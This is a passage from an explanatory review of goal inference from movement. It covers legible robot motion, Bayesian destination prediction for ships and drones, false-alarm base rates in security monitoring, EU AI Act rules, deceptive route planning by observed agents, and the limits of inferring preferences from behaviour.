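Each trained policy received only the structure, the unused pieces and its own picture as input. Robots that have trained together may therefore coordinate well without explicitly inferring each other's goals, and robots on the same network can often transmit their goals directly. Inference matters more when a robot meets an unfamiliar machine that doesn't communicate. The program by Yin and colleagues, demonstrated on a drone and a four-legged robot, shows that the usual methods can work when the agent is a robot. It does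 not yet show two robots interpreting each other's movements and adjusting their own plans.

### Movements that reveal the robot's goal

People also have to infer the goals of robots. Someone clearing a table next to a robot needs to see early which dish it is reaching for, so that they can take another. The robot can make this easier by planning its movement with a model of the observer.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which people easily confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. A diary in its owner's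 usual scrawl is predictable but hard for a stranger to read.

In their model, the observer expects robots to be efficient. The most predictable path to a goal is therefore the cheapest one, and other paths become exponentially less predictable as their cost rises. For legibility, the robot calculates the posterior that the observer would have at each moment, using the maximum-entropy likelihood, and averages the probability of its true goal G* over the movement:

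legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the duration of the movement. The factor T − t gives the early part more weight, because an observer benefits little from learning the goal when the hand has nearly arrived.

Suppose two objects stand side by side, 20 centimetres apart, and the robot's hand starts 30 centimetres back from the midpoint between them. The robot's goal is the object on the right. The hand can move straight to it, or move diagonally to the right until it is directly in front of the object and then go forward. The second path is 8% longer. The table gives the probability an observer would assign to the right-hand object, assuming equal priors, a penalty of 0.5 per centimetre and the detour weight as the likelihood.

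| Share of the movement seen | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Half | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Three quarters | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the early moments weighted more heavily, these rows give a legibility of about 0.71 for the straight path and 0.77 for the bent one. The straight path is efficient for reaching the right-hand object, but its beginning is also nearly efficient for reaching the left-hand one. The bent path wastes a little effort if the robot wants the right-hand object and much more if it wants the left-hand one. But an observer who already knew the goal would consider the bent path less than a third as probable as the straight one, so the robot gives up some predictability to become more legible.

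Animators have long used exaggeration for the same purpose, and some roboticists program such techniques directly. Here the exaggeration follows from the formula, because the robot starts with an ordinary path and changes it in small steps that each raise the legibility score.

Without a limit, this procedure exaggerates the robot's movement too much. The posterior compares only the goals on the list, so a wild swing to the right still counts in favour of the right-hand object as long as it would be even less sensible for the left-hand one. A real observer might decide that the robot is broken or has some other goal. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore restricts the search to paths that are not too unpredictable. In its studies with people new to the system, legibility rose significantly within this limit. Beyond it, the movement became confusing, and people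 were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

Experiments with a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human actor supported the claim that predictable and legible movements can conflict. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also tested the two kinds of movement in a physical task that people and a robot did together. Performance improved, the collaboration became more fluent, and people reported more trust and comfort. These results matter more for practical use than whether viewers can guess a goal from a recording.

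A robot still needs to know what a particular observer considers efficient, which Dragan and Srinivasa call a key challenge. The observer may expect the robot's hand to travel in a straight line, even though a curve is much easier for the arm's joints. If the robot misjudges what the observer expects, the bend it adds as a hint may look like part of its normal reach, or like a hint about a different object.

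The same approach can convey more than a destination. When Chandra and colleagues animated a robot that wanted to help another character as efficiently as possible, the robot often looked indifferent, because it did nothing if the other character was already at its destination. Their program instead searched for a scene in which the simulated audience would assign a high probability to "helping" at every moment. It found one in which the robot pushes the other character to its destination and then steps back. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the relationship between two characters in animations made this way. But the program could also choose where the characters started and whether their attempts to move succeeded, which a real robot can't do for the people around it.

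## How is goal inference used in security, and can it be misled?

Unlike a legible robot, the ships, drones and people that security staff watch have no reason to make their goals clear, and a few try to hide them. Nearly all of them are harmless, and how useful an alarm is depends at least as much on how rare threats are as on how good the motion model is.

### Systems in use, tests and proposals

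The best-documented deployment is Nordic Warden, a system for tracking ships. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries led by Britain, activated it after Estlink2, an undersea cable in the Baltic, was damaged on Christmas Day 2024. Finnish authorities suspected that a tanker was responsible. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the system uses AI to calculate the risk posed by each ship that enters any of 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel and the Baltic. Its data include the AIS signals with which ships broadcast their positions. Staff have also registered ships from Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries oil despite sanctions, to watch them more closely. If the system detects a possible threat, it follows the ship and warns the member countries and NATO. The Joint Expeditionary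 Force's *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024) describes an earlier operation, in which ships and aircraft monitored vessels whose past or present behaviour seemed to warrant investigation.

The government's announcement gives no algorithm or error rates, so it is unclear whether the risk score involves inferring a goal. Knowing a ship's destination would not be enough to tell whether its crew means to damage an undersea cable, since many harmless ships cross cables on their way to port. The government also wants to prevent damage from extreme negligence, where there is no hostile goal to infer.

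The evidence on drones comes from trials. In December 2018, reported drone sightings near Gatwick Airport disrupted hundreds of flights, and nobody found a culprit. According to the University of Cambridge's *Real-time drone intent monitoring could enable safer use of drones*, existing surveillance systems could incorporate a method for such cases that was tested on recorded radar data. The laboratory test by Yin and colleagues had only eight runs, four of them with a drone.

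Other work uses the word "intent" more loosely. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) tests a classifier on aircraft tracks that a set of rules had labelled as attacking or not attacking. Nobody knew what the pilots intended, so the classifier's accuracy measures its agreement with the rules. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) proposes an "intent" engine for drones and reports a bug that its developers found and fixed. When three detectors picked up only background noise, all of them reported that there was no drone, but the program counted their confidence in this answer as evidence of a drone and calculated a threat score of 0.68. Rohde & Schwarz's *Large area detection of malicious and non-cooperative drones* is sales material, and the functions it lists are detecting, locating and stopping drones, none of which requires inferring a goal.

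There is less evidence that goal inference works on people in crowds or guarded buildings. Seaman and colleagues simulated their chase through Bremen. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* includes a system that recognises suspicious behaviour in a crowd as an example, but this is legal guidance and doesn't show that such a system works.

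### Bridging distributions

*Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions* (Ahmad, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for inferring a tracked object's destination from a series of noisy position readings and a list of possible destinations, such as harbours. An ordinary tracking program extends a ship's present motion, so its predictions become less certain further into the future. The method adds the condition that a ship bound for a harbour must end up there, so the ship's possible paths spread out in the middle of the voyage and come together at the end.

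The program works as follows:

1. For each combination of a destination and a possible arrival time, it starts a Kalman filter. Each filter estimates where the ship is now and where it will be on arrival. The arrival position has a normal distribution centred on the harbour, which allows for the harbour's size.
2. Each filter predicts the next reading.
3. When the reading arrives, each filter multiplies its running likelihood by the probability density it had given to that reading. It then corrects its estimate of the ship's position.
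4. For each destination, the program averages the likelihoods over the arrival times, weighting each time by its prior probability.
5. Bayes' rule turns these averages into a probability for each destination.

In the simplest version, the ship moves at random but must reach the harbour at time T. Its expected position at time t is a fraction t/T of the way along the straight line from its starting point to the harbour. The variance around that position is σ² × t × (T − t) / T in each direction, which is zero at the start and end of the trip and largest halfway through.

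Suppose harbour A is 20 km east and 10 km north of the ship's starting point, and harbour B is 20 km east and 10 km south. The voyage takes 100 minutes, and σ² is 0.25 km² per minute. After 40 minutes, a ship bound for A should be about 8 km east and 4 km north, and a ship bound for B should be about 8 km east and 4 km south, with a standard deviation of 2.4 km in each direction. The observer sees the ship 8 km east and 2 km north, which is 2 km from the expected position for A and 6 km from the expected position for B. The observed position is therefore about 14 times as probable if the ship is bound for A. With equal priors, the probability that it is bound for A is 0.94.

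If the voyage is equally likely to take 100 or 200 minutes, the probability of A falls to 0.87. Early in a long voyage, the routes to the two harbours have hardly separated, so being slightly to the north is weaker evidence for A.

With exact readings and this simple motion model, the ship's route between its start and its latest position doesn't affect the comparison of harbours, just as with the detour weight. Ahmad and colleagues also built bridges from models that include velocity, and in those the ship's current speed and heading also affect the comparison.

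They tested the method on simulated ships that started about 20 km offshore and headed for one of six harbours, arriving 50 to 250 minutes later. Considering 15 possible arrival times for each harbour takes 90 filters, which can run in parallel. Over 100 voyages, considering several arrival times worked better than assuming that every ship would take 250 minutes, but using more than nine brought no further gain. In most of the ten voyages they show, the program identified the harbour early. The exceptions were mostly ships that seemed to be heading somewhere else until they turned sharply partway.

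The simulator generated these voyages from the same bridge model that the program used to interpret them, and the position readings were accurate to about a metre. The test therefore shows that the calculation works but provides little evidence about real captains.

The real data came from 50 pointing gestures that four people made towards a touchscreen in a car, which showed 21 icons about 2 cm apart. Bridges with velocity identified the intended icon earliest, ahead of rules based on the nearest icon or the direction of the finger, especially during the first 70% of the gesture. Ahmad and colleagues describe the method as needing little training. They fitted the motion models to only five gestures, but took the prior over arrival times from more than 4,000.

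A later paper, *On Destination Prediction Based on Markov Bridging Distributions*, reports a version that needs about 65% less computation for certain motion models.

A bridging program has no map, so it can't account for obstacles. In the drone example by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, closing one entrance to an enclosure changed the goals inferred from an identical path, but a bridging program would give the same probabilities in both cases. If a headland blocked the way to harbour A, so that ships had to steer towards B to get round it, the program would treat this as evidence for B. The method therefore suits open water and open sky much better than buildings. In open settings it has advantages over a grid-based planner, because it handles momentum and irregularly timed readings without extra work.

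### Drones with unlisted destinations

A drone may be heading for a place that is not on a prepared list of possible destinations. *Jump Particle Filtering Framework for Joint Target Tracking and Intent Recognition* (Liang, Ahmad and Godsill, 2023) covers this case by modelling the goal as a hidden point that pulls the drone like a spring. The point stays still for a while and then jumps, as when the drone reaches one waypoint and sets off for the next. A particle filter samples possible sets of jump times and runs a Kalman filter for each set. The output is a probability distribution for the goal's location over the whole area, so an operator can draw a zone on the map at any time and calculate the probability that the goal is inside it.

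In 100 simulated flights, the average error in the estimated goal was 14 metres, compared with 19 metres for an earlier model in which the goal drifts all the time. A version given a list of the true waypoints had an average error of 12 metres. This version also includes the hypothesis that the drone is going to none of the listed places. Without such a hypothesis, a program that lists only protected sites would classify every passing drone as heading for one of them. *If and When a Driver or Passenger is Returning to Vehicle* (2017), which applies bridges to people walking in a car park, also allows for the possibility that a person isn't returning to the car.

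Liang and colleagues also used recordings from a Thales radar near the port of Antwerp, where a small drone was surveying an area. Inferring the drone's goal improved tracking only slightly, reducing the average position error from 13.4 to 12.6 metres. To test warnings, they drew an artificial protected zone near the radar and examined two flying objects. For the object that entered the zone, the estimated probability that it was heading there passed 50% as much as 20 to 30 seconds before it arrived. The program correctly classified the other object as not a threat.

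Half a minute might be enough to warn incoming flights. But two objects are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and false alarms at an airport are expensive. Simon Godsill, who led the project, told the University of Cambridge that disabling a drone in civilian airspace is prohibited, so the only option is to close it to flights.

The program also infers a drone's destination but not its operator's motive, so a lost hobbyist and an attacker flying the same course would get the same score. An earlier paper from the project, *Detection of malicious intent in non-cooperative drone surveillance* (2021), uses "malicious intent" to describe a drone that is about to leave its permitted area or enter a prohibited one.

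### Rare threats and false alarms

Suppose one ship in 10,000 is hostile, and a certain track is 100 times as likely for a hostile ship as for a harmless one. Most people would find such a track alarming. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ship is hostile is

(0.0001 × 100) / (0.0001 × 100 + 0.9999 × 1) = 0.0099

or about 1%. The same track means very different things depending on how common hostile ships are:

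| Share of ships that are hostile | Probability that this ship is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

The last row shows a program's result if its designer lists "hostile" and "harmless" as two goals with equal priors. Equal priors are a reasonable default when the goals are two doors in a corridor, but here they turn a 1% risk into near certainty.

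Suppose the program raises an alarm for 90% of hostile ships and 0.9% of harmless ones, and 100,000 ships pass in a year. It would catch nine of the ten hostile ships and also flag about 900 harmless ones. For half of the alarms to be real, an alarm would have to be about 10,000 times as likely for a hostile ship as for a harmless one. None of the motion models described here has been shown to come close to that ratio.

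An alarm that is wrong 99% of the time can still be useful if responding to a false alarm does little harm. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as making an unnecessary radio call, staff should call every ship with a 1% chance of being hostile. If boarding a harmless ship is a tenth as bad as missing an attack, they should board only ships with more than roughly a 10% chance of being hostile. It makes sense to respond in stages, with each stage adding evidence.

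If the ship has also switched off its AIS signal, which hostile ships do 50 times as often as harmless ones, the probability that it is hostile rises from 1% to 33%. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent among harmless ships and among hostile ones. But an electrical fault might make a harmless ship both drift off course and go silent, and multiplying the two ratios would then exaggerate the evidence.

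Registering suspect ships in advance, as Nordic Warden does, has much the same effect as raising the prior probability that they are hostile. If one registered ship in 100 is hostile, the original track raises that probability to 50%. Registration helps only if it is based on separate evidence. If staff add ships because of earlier alarms, each false alarm makes the next one more likely.

The same arithmetic applies to people, who may be questioned or searched because of how they walked through a station. Some people are also likely to be flagged by mistake more often than others. A cleaner who visits every gate, or someone who can't use the stairs, takes an unusual route every day, and a program that judges each day separately could flag the same person repeatedly.

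### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act contains two bans that bear on inferring intent from movement, both in force since February 2025. One covers AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. This ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

According to the European Commission, a system that flags reasonably suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd can fall outside this ban if a person meaningfully reviews the result before anyone acts on it. Predictions about places rather than people also fall outside it. A risk score for a ship or an unidentified drone probably would as well, at least until someone uses it to assess the person in charge. An odd route alone is a harder case, because a 1% probability is unlikely to count as a fact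 linked to a crime.

The other ban covers "emotion recognition" in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act's definition of the term also includes systems that infer people's intentions from biometric data, and the Commission counts gait, posture and body movements as biometric data. A program that tracks how employees move and infers that one is about to steal could therefore be illegal. A similar program used on customers would not fall under this ban, but would be a high-risk system under the Act. It is less clear whether a series of positions on a floor plan, without information about how the person's body moves, counts as biometric data.

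High-risk systems will have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, data and human oversight. An amending regulation postponed these requirements by 16 months for the category that includes emotion recognition and police risk assessments, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The Act's transparency requirements have applied since August 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026.

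The Act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for defence, but an airport operator or a police force would have no such blanket exemption.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related practice, the automated screening of air passengers' booking data for links to terrorism and serious crime. It required a person to review every match individually, using objective criteria, to find false positives and prevent discrimination. Base rates make this review difficult. In the example above, 99 of every 100 people flagged are innocent, so a reviewer could be right 99% of the time by clearing everybody. A reviewer who trusted the program would wrongly accuse all 99. The Commission's guidance warns about this tendency to trust the program, which is known as automation bias.

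### Agents that know they are being watched

Everything so far assumes that the agent moves as it would if nobody were watching. An agent that knows it is being watched may instead do the opposite of legible motion and hide its goal, by choosing a route that fits several goals equally well or one that suggests the wrong goal.

Masters and Sardina studied how to deceive an observer by inverting their own method of goal recognition. As *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) explains, they count a step as deceptive if it leaves some other goal at least as probable as the true one. They also show that each goal has a radius within which deception no longer helps, so the agent should go straight to the goal. On the grid, this is the eight-step boundary around A. Inside it, the agent can't mislead the observer about how the goals rank, but it may be too late for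 the observer to respond.

This analysis assumes a naive observer. An observer who expects deception can include it in the model, as Seaman and colleagues did for their chaser. But this can cause false alarms, because people who are lost or killing time also take ambiguous routes, and they are far more common than people trying to deceive.

No observer can detect a perfect imitation from movement alone. If a hostile ship follows exactly the course a harmless one would, the track is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the probability that the ship is hostile stays at one in 10,000. The observer then needs other evidence. AIS data may not help, because ships broadcast it themselves and can falsify it or stop sending it, but radar can check the positions they report.

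The observer can also intervene and see how the agent reacts. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) points out that most research on deceptive routes assumes a passive observer, and instead considers one who can interfere with the agent's surroundings. For example, a coastguard could ask a ship to keep five kilometres further from a cable. Most harmless captains would lose a few minutes by agreeing, but a hostile one would have to give up the approach or openly refuse.

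### Designing spaces so that goals show early

An observer who controls the space can change its layout before anyone arrives, so that goals become clear sooner. Researchers call this *goal recognition design*. They often measure a layout by its *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an efficient agent can take before its goal becomes clear.

On the open grid, where A is due east and B mostly north, an efficient agent can take two steps east without revealing which goal it is heading for, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 2. Adding a low wall along the north side of the first two squares east of the start reduces this to 0. An efficient agent going to B must now go north immediately, though its journey still takes ten steps, and the route to A is unchanged.

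The wall also helps when the agent is careless or deceptive. After two steps east, the detour weight with β = 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.73, up from 0.50 without the wall. An agent going to B can still start out towards A, but this now adds two steps to its route, where before it added none.

Earlier design methods needed a lot of computation and often assumed that agents were optimal or nearly so, but real people don't follow shortest paths so exactly. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, instead train a model to estimate worst-case distinctiveness for a given layout and pattern of behaviour. They then adjust the layout step by step to lower the estimate, within limits on what may change. In their experiments with people, the resulting layouts made goals easier to recognise.

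Outside the laboratory, a marked shipping lane or a separate path to a staff entrance could work in the same way. If harmless traffic has a convenient route that stays clear of the protected site, fewer harmless tracks will resemble hostile ones, so there will be fewer false alarms without any change to the inference program. Such a layout can't help detect an agent whose hostile goal lies on the ordinary route, such as a ship that drags its anchor across a cable while keeping to its lane.

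## When does a wrong model of the agent produce a wrong goal?

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the goals on the list, however badly they all explain the movement. On the same open grid, with goal A at (10,0) and goal B at (2,8), an agent might walk four steps east and then three south, to (4,−3), which is an odd route to either goal. The trip to A will now take at least 16 steps instead of 10, and the trip to B at least 20 instead of 10, so the detours are 6 and 10 steps. With β = 0.5, the detour weights are only 0.050 and 0.007. Yet the probability of A is 0.88, the same as at (4,0), when the agent was on a shortest route to A. In both places the detour to A is four steps shorter than the detour to B, and only that difference affects the posterior.

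The agent is probably going somewhere else. The shortest path from the start to (4,−3) takes seven steps, so the walk is perfectly efficient for (8,−6), or for any other square further south and east. The observer can't infer this because no such square is on its list of possible goals. Similarly, the software in the Tempe crash did not include crossing the road as an explicit goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

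### Leaving room for an unknown goal

The simplest remedy is to add "somewhere else" to the list of possible goals. Suppose the observer gives this unknown goal the same prior as A and B, and a fixed weight of 0.2 in place of a likelihood. At (4,−3), the probability of A drops from 0.88 to 0.19, and the probability of the unknown goal is 0.78.

A designer can choose the weight by deciding how long a detour to allow. With equal priors, the unknown goal becomes more probable than a listed one when the detour exceeds −ln(weight)/β, which is 3.2 steps for a weight of 0.2 and β = 0.5. If people on their way to listed places often add six steps, the weight should be no more than about 0.05.

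Another way to choose the weight is to use records of past journeys. Only the product of prior and weight matters, so an equal prior with a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a prior of 1/11 with a weight of 1. That would be a sensible choice if one journey in 11 ended at an unlisted place and the observed path were always a natural way to get there. But the second condition is unrealistic, because walking south isn't a natural way to reach an unlisted place in the north.

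To correct for this, the observer can average the detour weights over every square of the map, treating each square as equally likely to be the goal. On a map that extends ten squares in every direction from the start, the average is 0.37 at (4,0) and 0.16 at (4,−3). The table compares the results.

| Observer's list | A at (4,0) | Unknown at (4,0) | A at (4,−3) | Unknown at (4,−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
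| A and B only | 0.88 | – | 0.88 | – |
| With unknown goal, fixed weight 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| With unknown goal anywhere on the map | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Both versions make the observer slower to recognise an agent that is going to A. With the fixed weight, the probability of A can never exceed 1/1.2, or 0.83, even when the agent is one step away, so a robot that waits for a probability of 0.9 before helping would never help. The averaged version reaches 0.89 at that distance, because few unlisted squares would still explain such a long walk east. It also gives some information about where the unknown goal might be, which the fixed weight doesn't.

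Rosa and colleagues avoid choosing a weight. They sample complete paths, some of which end at a given goal, and keep those that begin with the observed actions. The probability that the agent is heading for the goal is the share of the kept paths' total weight that belongs to paths ending there. The difficulty is then getting a sample that includes plausible paths to other places. If no sampled path begins with the observed actions, they set the probability to zero. They did not test the method on an observed agent.

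Most goal-recognition programs can only choose from a fixed list of goals. Elhadad and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and suggest detecting novelty or discovering goals as future work. Doering and colleagues likewise assume a fixed set of places. People may be similarly limited. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) argues that they generally look for explanations among goals they already know, partly because imagining other goals takes effort.

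### Lowering confidence when the movement looks odd

A poor fit can have causes other than a missing goal. The agent at (4,−3) might be going to A around a puddle that isn't on the observer's map, or it might be drunk. An observer who can't tell which explanation is right can still become less confident about the agent's goal.

By contrast, the cost-difference formula of Ramírez and Geffner makes A more probable when the agent wanders off. If the observer includes the detours, the probability of A is 0.81 at (4,0) and 0.88 at (4,−3). Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, prove that the most probable goal always becomes more probable when the path's cost rises by the same amount for every goal. This happens because the curve 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)) is fairly flat when detours are small, which compresses the differences between goals, and approaches a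 plain exponential as detours grow. In one of their examples, an agent sets off towards one of three goals and then walks in loops. With β = 0.1, the probability of that goal rises from 0.42 when the loops begin to 0.48 after nine of them. A plain exponential gives 0.48 throughout, which is consistent but still ignores the loops.

Their solution is to lower β as the path gets worse. They measure the agent's rationality as

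r = the largest value, over all goals, of (cost of the cheapest route) / (cost of the cheapest route through the observed positions)

and set β to r to the power γ, where γ controls how quickly confidence drops. If the path is efficient for at least one goal, r is 1. At (4,−3) it is 10/16, or 0.625. With γ = 2 and a maximum β of 0.5, β falls to 0.20 and the probability of A to 0.69. In the looping example, the three goals end up almost equal. In another, an agent zigzags between goals, and the original formula with β = 1 gives one goal 0.98 and then, about six steps later, another goal more than 0.99. The new formula gives them 0.63 and 0.60.

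These paths are hand-made, so they show that the formula does what its designers wanted but not that its probabilities are accurate. The formula also never changes the ranking of the goals. If the true goal is missing, the probabilities of the listed ones become more equal but still add up to 1. After a mistake, r cannot recover, because the cost of a route through the observed positions never falls. If someone takes one wrong turn and then walks straight to A, r stays reduced all the way. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) proposes using examples of an agent's behaviour to learn how to weight different moments and when to disregard the past.

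In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) infer β while the person is moving. They treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently fits, whatever the reason, rather than as a trait of the person. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with the softmax rule after every movement. Between updates it evens out these probabilities slightly, so that older movements count for less. It can also keep and update a probability for each combination of β and goal in this way.

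Suppose an observer on the grid knows that the goal is A and considers only two values of β, 2 and 0.1, equally likely at first. After four steps east, the probability that β is 2 is 0.99. The first step south lowers it to 0.89, the second to 0.25 and the third to 0.01. These figures omit the evening-out between updates. At (4,−3), an observer certain that β is 2 would give a 98% chance that the next step is towards A, but this observer gives only 56%.

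In the experiment, 16 people each walked three routes while cameras recorded their positions. On the first, they went straight to a goal that the robot knew about. On the second, they had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. On the third, they visited two known goals and then returned to the start, which the robot didn't know was a goal. Fisac and colleagues replayed the 48 recordings to the robot, a simulated drone that had to cross the same space, and compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10.

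All three versions did about equally well on the first route. When people avoided the spill, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. It also reached its destination sooner. On the route with the unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that inferred β was several seconds faster.

This is good evidence that a robot can adapt usefully to a person who does something unexpected. But the fixed values were extreme, and a well-chosen value in between might have narrowed the gap. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone. The drone allowed a collision probability of up to 1%, which it estimated from the riskiest single moment of its route. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, but they expect frequent replanning to make up for it.

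A low β is also a poor description of a person walking to a place that isn't on the model's list of goals. The model predicts near-random steps, but the person is probably walking in a straight line. The forecast includes the person's path only because it spreads over a large area. This is enough for a drone that needs to keep its distance, but a robot that has to open the right door can't use the forecast to choose one. Likewise, in the simulations by Yin and colleagues, inferring β alone did not raise the probability of the true goal.

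### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from flaws

An observer can't always work out how an agent's planning is flawed, and correct for it, by watching the agent for longer. Suppose the observer allows a 1% chance that the agent confuses A with B, so that it walks to A when it wants B. An agent with this flaw that wants B takes exactly the same steps as an agent that wants A and plans well. With equal priors on the goals, the odds that the agent wants A and plans well, rather than wants B and has the flaw, are 99 to 1 both before it moves and after it reaches A.

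Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this argument in general form for reward functions. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of a person's biases. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, every reward function fits, because there is a planner that ignores it and produces the person's actual behaviour. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf is at least half as bad as the worst possible choice under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

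That much is unsurprising, because the observer has assumed nothing about the planner. The usual way out of such problems is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
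- The person gets a reward for doing whatever they actually do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing whatever they actually do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation must also include details such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who competently pursues a goal from one who wants the exact opposite and always fails, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program.

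The proofs about the absurd explanations assume a "reasonable" programming language, because in a contrived language any explanation can be short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that sensible explanations are longer. Their evidence is that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers, and researchers have long failed to find a simple theory of human rationality.

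Armstrong and Mindermann also answer several objections. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the absurd explanations, because they can be fast too. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each absurd explanation has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but it could still allow a combination that uses one in half of all situations and another in the rest. Another idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. They consider this extremely difficult in practice, and it assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

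An observer who could look inside the agent would have more evidence about its goal. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, its code could show which explanation is right, but only if the observer knew what its variables stood for. If Alice were human, we could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still rely on assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

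Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree about what someone wants and where they went wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. The result implies that inferring goals requires some information from outside the behaviour, not that it is hopeless. Every method supplies that information, usually by assuming that agents prefer more efficient routes. Even weak assumptions like this exclude the three absurd explanations. The result doesn't establish which assumptions are correct, so a program with the wrong ones can fit the behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) summarises a related result that Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025: differences between an agent's internal model of the world and its real environment limit what can be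 inferred about its goals from its behaviour.

Destinations are an easier case than values. When a person reaches the kitchen, makes coffee and sits down, an observer can be fairly sure what the goal was. Recordings of completed journeys therefore come with fairly reliable goal labels, and an observer can use them to learn a person's habits before inferring the next goal. The method for drone and spacecraft controls in an earlier section also began with tasks whose goals were known.

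### Habits and limited attention

People depart from the most efficient route in consistent ways. Elhadad and colleagues cite evidence that walkers prefer routes with fewer turns and familiar landmarks. Lancia and colleagues found that people weigh the time a shortcut would save against the mental effort of planning away from a route they know. The softmax rule treats such choices as random errors that should average out, but habits don't, so each repetition counts as further evidence for the wrong goal.

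GRAIL, the method by Elhadad and colleagues, learns how an agent behaves on the way to each goal from recordings of earlier trips. It then scores each goal by how closely a new partial path matches the behaviour learned for that goal. To test the example of the walker who likes the park, they placed two goals in the north-east and south-east corners of a small grid. The simulated agent always went north first to reach the north-eastern goal and east first to reach the south-eastern one. Given 20% to 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL identified every goal correctly, while GRAQL, which learns efficient behaviour by trial and error, did no better than guessing.

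The perfect score was easy to get because the agent's first move revealed the goal to anyone who knew the habit. The results for agents that made unnecessary turns are more informative. These are F1-scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, for six possible goals. The table shows only the simplest version of GRAIL, which copies the recorded actions directly.

| Agent | Part of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL |
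|---|---|---|---|
| Makes unnecessary turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Makes unnecessary turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Efficient | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Efficient | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

With efficient agents, this version did worse than GRAQL, though another version of GRAIL did slightly better. Learning an agent's habits helps when it has them, but it requires recordings for every goal, and Elhadad and colleagues had programmed all the habits here.

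Limited attention causes a different kind of error, in which the agent plans well but leaves something out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who first chooses which objects to think about and then plans as if the others didn't exist. Thinking about each object takes effort, so the driver tends to include only those that would change the plan. Habits also influence the choice. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would notice.

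The observer infers these biases from the driving. For each possible bias, it adds up the probability of the observed path over all the sets of objects the driver might have had in mind. It then picks the bias that makes the path most probable.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain an inattentive simulated driver with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver sees everything. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, as if the driver liked ice. The fitted model still drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes never reached the goal. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model mostly avoided the second. So a wrong assumption about attention can produce a false preference that also predicts the behaviour poorly.

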